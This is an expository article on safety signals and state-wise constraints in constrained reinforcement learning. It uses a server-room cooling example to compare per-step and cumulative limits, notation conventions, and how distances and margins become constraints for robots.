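# Safety signals in constrained control: what they measure and how they are defined

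## Why do some control problems need a limit at every step?

A safety signal is a quantity that a controller can read from the current state of a system, such as a room's temperature or a robot's distance from a wall, and that must stay within a fixed limit at every step. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) introduced the term in the context of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns to control something by trial and error, guided by a numerical score. Its examples were the temperatures and pressures in a datacenter, the joint angles and torques of a robot, and the gap between a self-driving car and the nearest obstacle. The term has unrelated meanings in drug monitoring, where it is early evidence that a medicine may cause harm, and in the psychology of fear, where it is a cue that an animal has learned to associate with the absence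 of danger.

Much of the research on safe control studies problems that limit a total or an average over time. Safety signals are used in a stricter kind of problem, which sets a limit at every step.

### A room with a cooler

Suppose a program operates the cooling unit in a server room. Every ten minutes it reads the thermometers and sets the cooler's power. The *state* s is the information the program can use to choose a setting, such as the indoor and outdoor temperatures. The *action* a is the power setting. The *transition* is the step from one state to the next, s′, and it can be partly random, since someone might leave the door open. The *reward* r(s,a) is the designer's numerical score for each step, here minus the electricity used. A *policy* π is the rule that picks an action in each state.

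These parts make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

where the expectation averages over possible runs and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

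With this reward, the best policy is to switch the cooler off and leave it off. The designer could add a penalty for heat to the reward, but would then have to guess how many kilowatt-hours a degree is worth, and a wrong guess gives a policy that overheats the room whenever electricity is expensive. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which Eitan Altman set out in 1999, treats energy use and heat separately. It adds one or more constraint functions c_i(s,a), each giving the value of a constrained quantity that results from taking action a in state s. The policy must keep those values within limits. For the server room, c(s,a) is the temperature that results from a given power setting.

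### What each kind of limit permits

The usual constraint in a CMDP is cumulative. It caps the expected total over a whole run:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^t\, c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le d_i$$

Here d_i is a budget for the run. Some versions drop the discount, and some divide by the number of steps to get an average. A state-wise constraint has no sum and no budget:

$$c_i(s_t,a_t)\le C_i\quad\text{for every step }t$$

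Suppose the hardware in the room tolerates 27°C, and compare two runs of four readings each.

| Run | Readings (°C) | Average | Highest | Average within 27? | Every reading within 27? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiky | 25, 25, 25, 31 | 26.5 | 31 | yes | no |
| Steady | 26.5, 26.5, 26.5, 26.5 | 26.5 | 26.5 | yes | yes |

A limit on the average allows both runs because the three cool readings offset the hot one. The state-wise limit applies to each reading separately, so the cool readings can't make up for the hot one.

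A policy that meets a limit at every step also meets a matching budget for the whole run, but the reverse isn't always true. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023) give this budget in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*: a policy that stays within C at each of the H+1 steps of a run also stays within a discounted total of C(1−γ^(H+1))/(1−γ). Without discounting, the budget is the limit times the number of steps, or 108 for four readings. Both runs in the table add up to 106, so both are within it.

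The expectation in the cumulative formula also averages across runs. Suppose the constraint function counts the steps above 27°C, and the budget is one such step per run. A policy that produces nine runs with no hot steps and then one run with ten meets that budget exactly. One reason *Safe Score Matching* (2026) gives for abandoning the cumulative form is that even an optimal policy can satisfy it while individual runs break the limit.

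Counting only the excess over the limit and setting the budget to zero would, in theory, enforce the limit at every step. An excess is never negative, so its expected total can be zero only if the probability of overheating is zero. In practice, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) report in their survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the standard algorithms for cumulative constraints still violate the limit when the budget is zero. A small positive budget can still limit the probability of overheating. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the fact that the probability of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of unsafe steps. So if the designer caps the expected number of hot steps at 0.01, the probability that a run overheats is at most 1%, but the cap doesn't limit how badly it overheats.

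The label "state-wise" covers more than one per-step formula. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* limits the expected cost at each step. If the room is at 25°C at noon on half of all days and at 28°C on the other half, the expected noon temperature is 26.5°C and the constraint holds, although the room breaks the limit on half of all days. The formula in the survey by Zhao and colleagues instead requires every transition in every run to comply. Dalal and colleagues, who worked with deterministic systems, also limit the observed value itself. Wachi and colleagues treat this difference between limiting expected and actual values as the main distinction among the seven formulations they review, and note that limits which must hold with probability one usually give more safety and less reward.

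A chance constraint is a compromise between a limit on the expected total and a hard limit at every step. It requires a run to stay safe at every step with probability at least 1−δ, for some small δ. In *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, Kushwaha and Biron (2025) distinguish all three constraints and describe the limit on the expected total as weaker than a hard limit at every point.

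State-wise limits are awkward for learning algorithms because a run of a thousand steps has a thousand constraints. The algorithm of Zhao, Chen and colleagues replaces them with a single constraint on the peak. It tracks the highest value so far in the run, starting from zero, and whenever a new value exceeds it, adds the difference to a running total. For the spiky run the additions are 25, 0, 0 and 6, which sum to 31, the peak. For the steady run they are 26.5 and three zeros. Because the peak is now expressed as a sum, existing methods for limiting sums can limit it. However, the algorithm limits the expected peak, which is still an average across runs.

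*MDPO* (2026) uses the same approach for a robot hand, placing both a cumulative and a state-wise limit on a single cost. The cumulative limit restricts the total unsafe behaviour in a run, and the state-wise limit restricts how unsafe any single step can be.

### Damage, wear and budgets

Which limit fits a quantity depends on whether a good moment can make up for a bad one. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a question of budgets, where the test is whether a system can save the quantity at one time and spend it at another. Fuel passes this test because a litre saved in the morning is still there in the afternoon, so only the total matters. The same is true of total exposure to a hazard and the server room's electricity bill. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*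 (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) adds the example of wear on factory machines, where a manager might accept faster production as long as the expected maintenance cost stays under a cap.

Some control problems need a limit at every step because a single violation can cause a collision or break equipment, and careful behavior at other steps cannot undo the harm. The same survey lists torque limits on robot arms, where exceeding the limit once can permanently damage the hardware, and pressure limits in chemical plants and reactors, where it can cause an explosion. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a glass, which may let go only when the glass stands on a stable surface. If the glass falls and breaks, the robot's earlier careful handling does not repair it.

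*Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) adopts a method in which a violation at any step carries a chance of forfeiting all later reward. A hard impact therefore counts at the moment it happens, and smooth motion elsewhere cannot dilute it. For some constraints, the designers keep that chance below one so that the robot can recover from mistakes and learn from them. A designer can therefore score a constraint state-wise without making it an absolute prohibition. Milosevic and colleagues say this explicitly about their own method, which also discounts the future after a violation and offers no hard guarantee for any single action.

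A cumulative budget can be the wrong constraint for driving. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) observes that a policy can meet its budget in expectation and still produce short bursts of unsafe behaviour, any one of which may end in a crash. The proposed method checks each action before the car executes it, against a threshold that tightens as the run uses up its budget, and substitutes a safer action when the check fails. Across four simulated driving tasks, the average collision rate was 0.0069 with this method and 0.0822 with an unconstrained policy. This comparison doesn't show how a policy trained on a cumulative budget would have done. The paper's guarantee covers the cost that the check measures, and it assumes that the estimate of this cost is accurate and that an acceptable substitute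 action always exists.

In power grids, a cumulative constraint suits limits that operators may allow to be exceeded temporarily, but most constraints must hold at every instant, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024). The review nonetheless cites work that relaxes per-step bounds on voltage and battery charge into a discounted total. One reason it gives for such choices is that they simplify the problem.

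A cumulative cost simplifies training because it has the same mathematical form as the return. A designer can subtract λ times the cost from the reward and train with ordinary algorithms, increasing λ when the policy exceeds its cost limit. Wachi and colleagues give this compatibility as a reason for the cumulative form's popularity. A paper may therefore use a cumulative formula for convenience, so the formula is rather weak evidence that the harm itself adds up over time.

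### Safety during training and safety of the finished policy

A limit "at every step" doesn't specify which steps count, because a learning program works through a long series of policies, π₁, π₂ and so on, before it settles on the last. The survey by Zhao and colleagues divides the field into *state-wise safety after convergence*, where only the final policy has to satisfy the limits, and *state-wise safety during training*, where every policy in the series has to.

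Overheating the server room while learning is harmless in a simulator but not on live equipment. A program that starts by trying power settings at random will overheat the room, probably many times. Penalties in the reward do not prevent this because, as Dalal and colleagues point out, the program has to break the limit often enough for the penalty to shape its behaviour.

Methods meant to be safe only after convergence typically discourage violations with soft penalties. They need fewer assumptions, are easier to apply to complicated machines, and can explore unsafe states, which often improves their final reward. However, they usually have no theoretical guarantee. For safety during training, the survey describes two approaches, both of which make the learner explore more cautiously. In the first, the designer defines a set of safe policies beforehand, typically with a barrier function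 (a function of the state, built so that keeping it non-negative keeps the system safe from then on), and pushes the learner back whenever it leaves that set. In the second, the learner starts from a policy known to be safe and widens its range only when the data confirm that the extension is safe too.

Both routes also need knowledge that a program learning from scratch lacks. Zhao, Chen and colleagues state that nobody can guarantee hard state-wise safety during training without prior knowledge of how the system responds to actions. This seems right, because a program that does not know whether a higher setting cools or heats the server room has no safe way to choose its first action. Learning from a fixed set of old records avoids the problem during training, since the program does not control the equipment then, but it defers the risk to deployment.

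Wachi and colleagues find that methods that aim for safety after convergence mostly use cumulative constraints, while methods that aim for safety during training mostly use per-step ones. But when safety must hold is a separate matter from the form of the limit, and other combinations exist. For example, *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also treats a problem in which a cumulative limit must hold with certainty even while the program learns.

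Dalal and colleagues set a demanding goal: to enforce limits at every state, with no violations at any point in learning. They rejected an earlier method, constrained policy optimization, because it keeps a policy within its constraints only in expectation, and their applications needed every visited state to be safe. Their prior knowledge came from logs of single steps, each recording a state, an action and the next state. In the experiments, they produced these logs by running 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and ending an episode whenever it broke a constraint, so their goal of zero violations covers only the learning after this phase. For real plants, they assume that such logs already exist from years of operation in which a conservative backup controller took over whenever a reading became unsafe.

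## What is a safety signal, and how does it differ from the constraint function?

A controller that has to respect a limit at every step needs to know what the constrained quantity is now and what it will be after the action under consideration. Dalal and colleagues use a separate function for each. The *constraint function* (in full, the immediate-constraint function) takes a state and an action and returns a number. The *safety signal*, written with a bar, takes only a state:

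$$c_i:\mathcal{S}\times\mathcal{A}\to\mathbb{R}\qquad\qquad \bar c_i:\mathcal{S}\to\mathbb{R}$$

Here 𝒮 is the set of states, 𝒜 the set of actions and ℝ the real numbers. The index i identifies the constrained quantity, since a system can have several, such as the readings of three thermometers, each with its own limit C_i.

In the systems that the 2018 paper studies, nothing is random: a function f gives the next state as s′ = f(s,a). One equation then connects the two functions:

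$$\bar c_i(s')=c_i(s,a)\quad\text{when } s'=f(s,a)$$

In the paper's datacenter example, c₁(s,a) is the temperature that a sensor will show after the controller takes action a in state s, and c̄₁(s′) is the temperature that the sensor shows in the resulting state s′. The constraint function predicts, before the action, the same number that the safety signal measures afterwards.

Dalal and colleagues say they introduced the safety signal to make later notation easier, and they use the name loosely, calling c_i(s,a) a safety signal in one caption. The difference still matters in practice for a controller. A sensor such as a thermometer can measure c̄_i(s), which they assume is already part of the state. No instrument can measure c_i(s,a) before the action is taken, so the controller needs a model to predict it. In the 2018 paper, that model is a linear approximation learned from logs.

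### One reading, before and after the action

Take the server room again, with its limit of 27°C and ten minutes between settings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hardware warms the room by 2°C per step and that each kilowatt of cooler power takes off 0.5°C. Then

$$c(s,a)=\bar c(s)+2-0.5\,a$$

and a short run might go like this:

| Time | Reading now, c̄(s) | Cooler power, a | Reading after the action, c(s,a) |
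|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 26.0°C | 3 kW | 26.5°C |
| 12:10 | 26.5°C | 1 kW | 28.0°C |
| 12:20 | 28.0°C | 6 kW | 27.0°C |
| 12:30 | 27.0°C | run ends | |

Each number in the last column reappears one row lower in the second column, as the equation requires.

At 12:10 the room is half a degree below the limit, so a controller that checks only the thermometer would allow 1 kW. That setting takes the room to 28.0°C. The constraint function gives this value at 12:10, before the room gets that warm. It also gives the power needed to stay within the limit, since 26.5 + 2 − 0.5a is at most 27 only if a is at least 3 kW. The signal alone can't give such a condition because it doesn't depend on a.

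At 12:20 the reading exceeds the limit, but the action is good because 6 kW brings the room back to 27.0°C. The controller's action at 12:20 cannot change the 12:20 reading. A check that judged each action by the reading at the time it was chosen would approve the 1 kW that overheated the room and reject the 6 kW that cooled it.

A fixed limit on the signal therefore becomes a changing limit on the action. In this run, the lowest acceptable power is 2 kW at 12:00, 3 kW at 12:10 and 6 kW at 12:20. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the 2018 method for this conversion. It starts with a limit on states, predicts the value in the next state, and permits only the actions whose predicted value stays within the limit.

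Unlike the signal, the constraint function also depends on the equipment. It is the signal applied to the next state, c_i(s,a) = c̄_i(f(s,a)), so it includes how the room responds. Suppose a fault halves the cooler's effect to 0.25°C per kilowatt. The thermometer, the limit and the 26.5°C reading at 12:10 all stay the same, but 3 kW now leads to 27.75°C instead of 27.0°C. A controller whose model predates the fault would keep choosing 3 kW.

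### The first reading and the last one

Dalal and colleagues write the limit in two places. In their statement of the overall problem it applies to the signal, c̄_i(s_t) ≤ C_i. In the calculation that corrects each action it applies to the constraint function, c_i(s,a) ≤ C_i. The two versions cover almost the same readings, but the second starts one step later:

$$c_i(s_0,a_0),\; c_i(s_1,a_1),\;\dots\;=\;\bar c_i(s_1),\;\bar c_i(s_2),\;\dots$$

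This list omits the reading in the first state, c̄_i(s₀). If the server room starts at 29°C and the controller chooses 8 kW, the next reading is 27.0°C and the limit on the constraint function holds, even though the run began with a violation. No action could have prevented that violation, so it makes sense to leave it out. But the designer must then assume or ensure that the first state is safe.

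Other formulations include the first state. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires the limit to hold from step 0 onwards for every possible starting state, so no policy can solve the problem if one of those states is unsafe. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) assigns a cost of 1 to each unsafe state and adds up these costs from step 0, so a run that begins in an unsafe state uses up part of its budget before the first action.

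The starting assumption can also enter through the experimental set-up, as it does for a controller of a simulated hypersonic aircraft. Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, first computes a set of states from which the aircraft can always stay within its hard limits. A state belongs to the set if some action leads to a next state that meets the limits and is itself in the set. Taken literally, this definition checks only the state after the action, so a state that already breaks a limit could qualify if one action repairs it. The simulator's reset rule mostly prevents runs from starting in such a state. After a hard violation it returns the aircraft to a fixed safe state, and otherwise the next run starts where the last one ended.

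A run of four actions passes through five states, so a program that records the safety signal just before each action misses the last state. If the simulator stops at the first violation, as in the 2018 experiments, the violating state is always the last one, and the program would record no violations. Dalal and colleagues avoid this problem by counting the episodes that ended in a violation.

### When the next state does not fix the value

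If a designer starts with a sensor, the equation between signal and constraint function holds automatically, because the constraint function is just the sensor's next reading. If the designer starts with a constraint function, a matching signal may not exist. It exists only if any two state-action pairs that lead to the same next state also have the same constraint value:

$$f(s_1,a_1)=f(s_2,a_2)\;\Rightarrow\; c_i(s_1,a_1)=c_i(s_2,a_2)$$

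Otherwise the signal would need two values in one state.

Among the 2018 paper's examples of safety signals, joint angles pass the test, since the angle is part of the robot's state. Torque, the twisting force that the motor applies, can fail it. Imagine an arm with one joint whose state consists of its angle and speed. In each step of 0.1 seconds the angle grows by 0.1 times the speed, and the speed grows by 0.1 times the torque. Compare a push from rest with a step in which the arm coasts:

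| | Angle before | Speed before | Torque applied | Angle after | Speed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 1.00 rad | 0 rad/s | 4 N·m | 1.00 rad | 0.4 rad/s |
| Coast | 0.96 rad | 0.4 rad/s | 0 N·m | 1.00 rad | 0.4 rad/s |

Both steps end at the same angle and speed. If the motor's limit is 3 N·m, only the push exceeds it, but we can't tell this from the final state. Storing the last torque in the state solves the problem. The final states are then (1.00, 0.4, 4) and (1.00, 0.4, 0), and the signal can be read from the third entry.

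Prediction may be unnecessary when the limit is on the command itself, because the controller can check its own command before acting. Kushwaha and colleagues, for example, limit the torque applied at step t, and they also describe a medical treatment program that may not exceed a maximum dose at any step. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (2021) calls such limits input constraints and separates them from state constraints, such as keeping a car in its lane. It adds that input constraints are typically hard, while state constraints may be soft.

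Torque can belong to either class. If the motor takes time to build up force, or the arm hits something, the torque in the joint differs from the torque the controller requested. A sensor in the joint measures a physical quantity whose value depends partly on its past, and its reading can serve as a safety signal. Dalal and colleagues don't specify which torque they mean, but they describe safety signals as observable physical quantities, which fits the measured torque better.

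Rastgoftar's aircraft has a limit that depends on both state and action. The controller sets the throttle and the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Four of the five hard limits depend only on the state: dynamic pressure, heating, and the highest and lowest permitted speeds (as multiples of the speed of sound). The fifth is on the load factor, the ratio of lift to weight, which depends on the angle of attack as well as the state. In this model lift is proportional to that angle, and the controller can choose angles from 3° to 15°, so the load factor can vary by a factor of five at the same altitude, speed and mass.

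The shielding method handles this by testing c_j(f(x,u),u) ≤ 0, where x is the state, u is the action and f(x,u) is the next state. The test evaluates each limit in the next state, using the action that led there. This gives a usable constraint function, but it has no matching safety signal unless the state also stores the last angle of attack. With five possible angles, storing it would increase the table from about 10,000 states to about 50,000. The test also leaves a small gap because the load rises at once when the controller switches from 3° to 15°, but the test evaluates it only at the end of the step, after altitude and speed have changed slightly.

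### When the next state is random

If someone may leave the server-room door open, the same state and action can lead to different temperatures, and there is no single next state to read the value from. Dalal and colleagues deal with this case in one sentence, proposing that c̄_i(s′) can be an expectation over the possible next states. The wording is awkward, since c̄_i(s′) is supposed to be the reading in one particular state. It is cleaner to leave the signal alone and put the average in the constraint function:

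$$c_i(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[\bar c_i(s')\big]$$

where P(·|s,a) gives the probability of each next state.

Like the limit on the expected noon temperature, this one can hold even if the room overheats half the time. For example, a temperature that is equally likely to be 24°C or 30°C averages exactly 27°C.

The alternatives are a chance limit, here with δ as the permitted probability of a violation at a single step, and a worst-case limit, which requires every possible next reading to comply. Three invented settings show how they differ:

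| Setting | Possible next readings | Expected reading | Probability of exceeding 27°C | Highest reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low power | 24°C or 30°C, equally likely | 27.0°C | 50% | 30°C |
| Medium power | 25°C (99%) or 40°C (1%) | 25.15°C | 1% | 40°C |
| High power | 26°C or 27°C, equally likely | 26.5°C | 0% | 27°C |

A limit on the expected reading allows all three power settings, a 5% chance limit rules out low power, and a worst-case limit leaves only high power. The medium setting is the hardest to judge because a chance limit treats a 1% risk of 40°C the same as a 1% risk of 27.1°C. If 40°C would destroy the hardware, either the chance limit is the wrong choice or δ needs to be far smaller.

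The number of steps δ covers also matters. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (2025) deals with limits that must hold with high probability at each time step, while *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a chance constraint whose probability applies to the whole run. The server-room controller takes 144 actions a day. If each carried an independent 1% risk of violation, the probability of a day without any violation would be only about 23%. To keep the risk for the whole day below 5% without assuming independence, the designer could limit the risk at each step to 5% divided by 144, or roughly 0.035%.

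Worst-case limits avoid these calculations, but they require a bound on what can happen. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* that strict compliance at every step is impractical in a random environment, since the cost may have no upper bound. If the temperature follows a bell curve, for instance, every setting has some tiny probability of exceeding any limit. One solution is to decide in advance which disturbances to consider. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, where they define a car's long-term safety against every disturbance within a specified set, so the result depends on how well that set is chosen.

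The 2024 paper by Zhao and colleagues instead limits the mean plus k times the variance. It applies this limit to the highest cost in a run, but a single step can illustrate the idea. The low-power setting has a mean of 27 and a variance of 9. For 95% confidence, the paper's formula gives k ≈ 1.45 and an upper bound of about 40°C, although the true maximum is 30°C. The bound is this loose because it has to hold for any distribution with that mean and variance. A designer who knows more about the room can set a much tighter bound.

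Some recent work postpones the choice of how to summarize the possible costs. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) gives each state and action a distribution of costs instead of one number. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions replacing the expected total cost with conditional value at risk, an average over only the worst outcomes. For the next temperature reading, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is 30°C at low power but 26.5°C at medium power, because the 40°C outcome makes up only a tenth of that worst 10%.

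None of this affects the original method when transitions are deterministic, because the mean, the chance and the worst case then all depend on the same reading. Wachi and colleagues therefore list it among methods whose per-step limits must hold with probability one. Applying it to a random system using the suggested expectation would put it among the weaker methods that limit only the expected value at each step.

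### How other papers write the same constraint

Papers on safe control use at least four notations for a per-step constraint, and the same letter can stand for different things.

Some papers write the constraint as a function of the state, c(s). For Mani and colleagues, this is a cost of 0 or 1, where 1 marks an unsafe state. *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals* also writes c_i(s), but its function returns a real number and the limit is zero, so it corresponds to c̄_i(s) − C_i in the 2018 notation of Dalal and colleagues. In that notation, c_i without the bar is a different function, which also depends on the action.

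The most familiar form is c(s,a). *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* uses it for a cost that the program receives at each step along with its reward. The formula alone doesn't show whether the cost describes the state before the action, the action itself or the state afterwards. In the 2018 paper, the cost always describes the state afterwards.

A third form, C(s,a,s′), includes the next state. Both the 2024 paper and the earlier survey by Zhao and colleagues use it. It is the most flexible of the four because it can return the next temperature, the torque just applied or the change between two readings. It also handles random transitions without averaging, since each possible next state has its own value. But the controller can't evaluate C(s,a,s′) until it observes s′, so it still needs a prediction to choose an action.

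Control engineers often write the constraint as h(x) ≤ 0, where x is the state. For the server room, h is the reading minus 27, so it is negative when the room is safe. Zhang and colleagues, Jiang and colleagues and *Safe Score Matching* all use this sign. Barrier functions usually use the opposite sign, so they are positive when the system is safe. Wachi and colleagues point out that changing the sign and setting the limit to zero makes the two conventions compatible. Anyone who forgets this conversion will steer the system towards danger.

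Applied to the run above, these conventions give quite different numbers for the same two moments:

| Convention | Used by | Value at 12:10 (26.5°C, 1 kW) | Value at 12:20 (28.0°C, 6 kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| c̄(s), the safety signal | Dalal and colleagues | 26.5 | 28.0 |
| c(s,a), the next reading | Dalal and colleagues | 28.0 | 27.0 |
| C(s), 0 or 1 | Mani and colleagues (2025) | 0 | 1 |
| c(s,a), a cost received at each step | *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) | depends on the simulator | depends on the simulator |
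| C(s,a,s′), if it returns the reading in s′ | Zhao and colleagues (2024) | 28.0, known at 12:20 | 27.0, known at 12:30 |
| h(x) ≤ 0 | Zhang and colleagues (2026) | −0.5 | +1.0 |

Papers sometimes mix the notations. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) defines a cost on states and actions but, in the same sentence, describes it as mapping the "state action transition tuple", which would include the next state. The slip is harmless because the formulas that follow consistently use c(s,a). Zhang and colleagues use c(x) for a marker that equals 1 when h(x) is positive and c(x,a) for a cost from the environment, and they warn that the two are distinct. *Safe Score Matching* uses c(s) differently, for the amount by which the state exceeds the limit, or zero if it doesn't.

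### Errors of one step

The simplest mistake is to use a limit written as c(s) ≤ C to approve actions. The check then finds the violation only after it has happened, as the 12:10 reading showed. A crude fix is to have the controller switch to full power at any reading above 25°C. The room warms by 2°C in a step with the cooler off, so no setting chosen at or below 25°C can take it past 27°C. This requires no prediction, but it gives up 2°C of usable range and uses a good deal of electricity.

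The opposite mistake is to check one step too far ahead. This would happen if a programmer put the 2018 constraint function, which already gives the next reading, into a test like Rastgoftar's, which also moves the system forward one step. The program would then check the reading after next. For example, at 12:20, a steady 5 kW would bring the room to 27.5°C at 12:30 and 27.0°C at 12:40. The test checks only the 27.0°C, so the 5 kW passes even though the room would still be too hot at 12:30.

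Mistakes in the training data can be worse. To learn how cooler power affects temperature, a program should match each action with the change that follows it. In the run above, 1 kW goes with a rise of 1.5°C and 6 kW with a fall of 1.0°C. If the log is off by one row, the program matches each action with the change before it, so 1 kW goes with a rise of 0.5°C and 6 kW with a rise of 1.5°C. More cooling then appears to heat the room, because the controller raised the power in response to the room getting hot. A correction based on this model would turn the cooler down whenever the temperature approached the limit.

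Limits that change over time create the same risk. Wachi and colleagues give the example of a speed limit that changes during a drive, and write the constraint as c(s_h,a_h) ≤ ξ_h, where ξ_h is the limit at step h. If c gives the next reading, ξ_h must be the limit that applies at that reading. If a server room's limit drops from 27°C to 25°C at 18:00, the setting chosen at 17:50 must meet the lower limit.

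## How does a position or a distance become a safety signal?

A temperature already fits the form "signal at most limit", because a higher reading is a worse one. Distance works the other way round, since a robot is in danger when the number is small. Multiplying both sides of the requirement by −1 puts it into the right form. If d is the distance to a wall and m is the smallest distance allowed, then

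$$d\ge m\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad -d\le -m$$

so the safety signal is c̄ = −d and its limit is C = −m. With m = 0.3 metres, a robot half a metre from the wall has a signal of −0.5, which is below the limit of −0.3. At 0.2 metres the signal is −0.2, which exceeds it.

The constraint −d ≤ −0.3 needs both minus signs. Dropping the one on the limit gives −d ≤ 0.3, which every position satisfies, including contact with the wall. Dropping both gives d ≤ 0.3, which keeps the robot within 0.3 metres of the wall. The signal and the limit must also use the same units. If the sensor reports centimetres but the limit is still in metres, the test at half a metre is −50 ≤ −0.3, and the robot continues to pass the test until it is 3 millimetres from the wall. Converting both to centimetres is safe, because multiplying the signal and the limit by the same positive number doesn't change which positions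 are allowed.

Chen, Sun and Liu (2025), in *Dexterous Safe Control for Humanoids in Cluttered Environments*, set the limit to zero and require d_min − d ≤ 0, where d is a humanoid robot's distance from an obstacle and d_min is the minimum allowed. They treat posture the same way. For staying upright, they take the robot's vertical axis and the true vertical as vectors of length 1, and their signal is the length of the difference between the two, minus a tolerance ε. A tolerance of 0.1 allows a lean of about 5.7°.

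A two-sided range needs two signals, one for each end:

$$x_{\min}\le x\le x_{\max}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x\le x_{\max}\ \text{ and }\ -x\le -x_{\min}$$

*Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction* (Paredes and Hereid, 2026) splits a range this way in simulations of the humanoid robot Digit. Digit's centre of mass may be at most 0.7 metres ahead of or behind the foot it stands on. The paper writes each half of this range as a quantity that must not be negative. In the notation of Dalal and colleagues, the two signals are p and −p, each with a limit of 0.7.

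The safety signal for Digit's foot placement uses a signed distance. To stop the legs from crossing, the swinging foot must land at least some width W to its own side of the standing foot. When the legs are uncrossed, the sideways distance d from the standing foot to the swinging foot is positive if the robot stands on its right foot and negative if it stands on its left. Paredes and Hereid therefore multiply d by a factor σ, which is +1 or −1, so that the result is positive in both cases. The signal is −σd and its limit is −W. The unsigned distance |d| would not detect crossed legs, because it is the same whether the foot lands 20 centimetres to the correct side or 20 centimetres to the wrong one.

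### Margins in the Ball and Spaceship tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested their method on two kinds of simulated task, each with a one-line geometry. In the Ball tasks, the controller sets the velocity of a ball that has to follow a target, which jumps to a new random place every two seconds. The ball must stay between 0 and 1 on each axis, and the run ends if it leaves. Ball-1D has one axis and so two walls, while Ball-3D has three axes and six walls. Each wall has its own signal:

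| Wall | Distance to it | Real boundary | Signal and limit given to the controller | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at 0 | x | x ≥ 0 | −x ≤ −0.1 | x ≥ 0.1 |
| at 1 | 1 − x | x ≤ 1 | x − 1 ≤ −0.1 | x ≤ 0.9 |

The *margin* is the gap between the limit given to the controller, here 0.1, and the point of real harm or failure, here the boundary at 0. Dalal and colleagues included it to give a moving object room to turn away. In the Ball tasks, the controller also acts only every fourth time-step, so a bad velocity lasts four time-steps before the controller can replace it.

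The Spaceship tasks use a smaller margin. The controller fires thrusters to bring a ship to a fixed target, either along a corridor between two parallel walls (Spaceship-Corridor) or inside a diamond of four walls (Spaceship-Arena), and the run ends if the ship's bow touches a wall. The corridor is 1 unit wide, with a margin of 0.05 on each side. That is half the ball's margin, although the ship probably needs more room because thrust changes its speed only gradually. The two margins can't be compared without the top speeds and the length of a step, which determine how far each object travels before a correction takes effect.

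The same margin removes a larger share of the usable space when there are more axes. A margin of 0.1 at each end removes 20% of the line in Ball-1D. In Ball-3D, it leaves a cube with sides of 0.8 and a volume of 0.512, so it removes almost half of the space. In the corridor, the 0.05 margins remove 10% of the width.

In the Ball tasks, this lost space does not reduce the reward available at the target, because targets appear only between 0.2 and 0.8 on each axis, where the ball can always reach them. The reward is 1 minus ten times the squared distance to the target, or zero if that would be negative. If a target could appear at the corner (1, 1, 1), the nearest permitted point would be (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), at a squared distance of 0.03, and the best possible reward would fall from 1 to 0.7. The Ball experiments therefore don't measure how much a margin reduces reward when a task requires working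 near the wall.

The margin also affects what counts as a violation. A ball at 0.95 exceeds its limit, but the run continues, so Dalal and colleagues would not count it as a violation. Their results of zero violations therefore mean that no ball left the cube from 0 to 1 and no ship's bow touched a wall, but some signals may still have exceeded their limits.

A designer can calculate a safety margin by adding up the sensor error and movement it must cover. Suppose a round robot has a radius of 0.20 metres and its position is measured at its centre, so it touches a wall when its centre is 0.20 metres away. If the sensor can be wrong by 0.03 metres and the robot can travel 0.05 metres before its next decision, the margin is 0.08 metres and the centre should stay at least 0.28 metres from the wall. In a corridor 1 metre wide, this leaves the centre a strip 0.44 metres wide. In a corridor 0.5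 metres wide, the two signals, one for each wall, require x ≥ 0.28 and x ≤ 0.22, where x is the centre's distance in metres from one wall. No position satisfies both, although the robot is only 0.40 metres wide and would physically fit.

### Which point of the body, and which obstacle?

A definition of "distance from the wall" has to specify which part of the robot it refers to. The rule in the Spaceship tasks applies only to the bow, so a run doesn't end if another part of the hull passes through a wall. That may be fine in a game-like simulation, but it would be a serious omission on a real vehicle.

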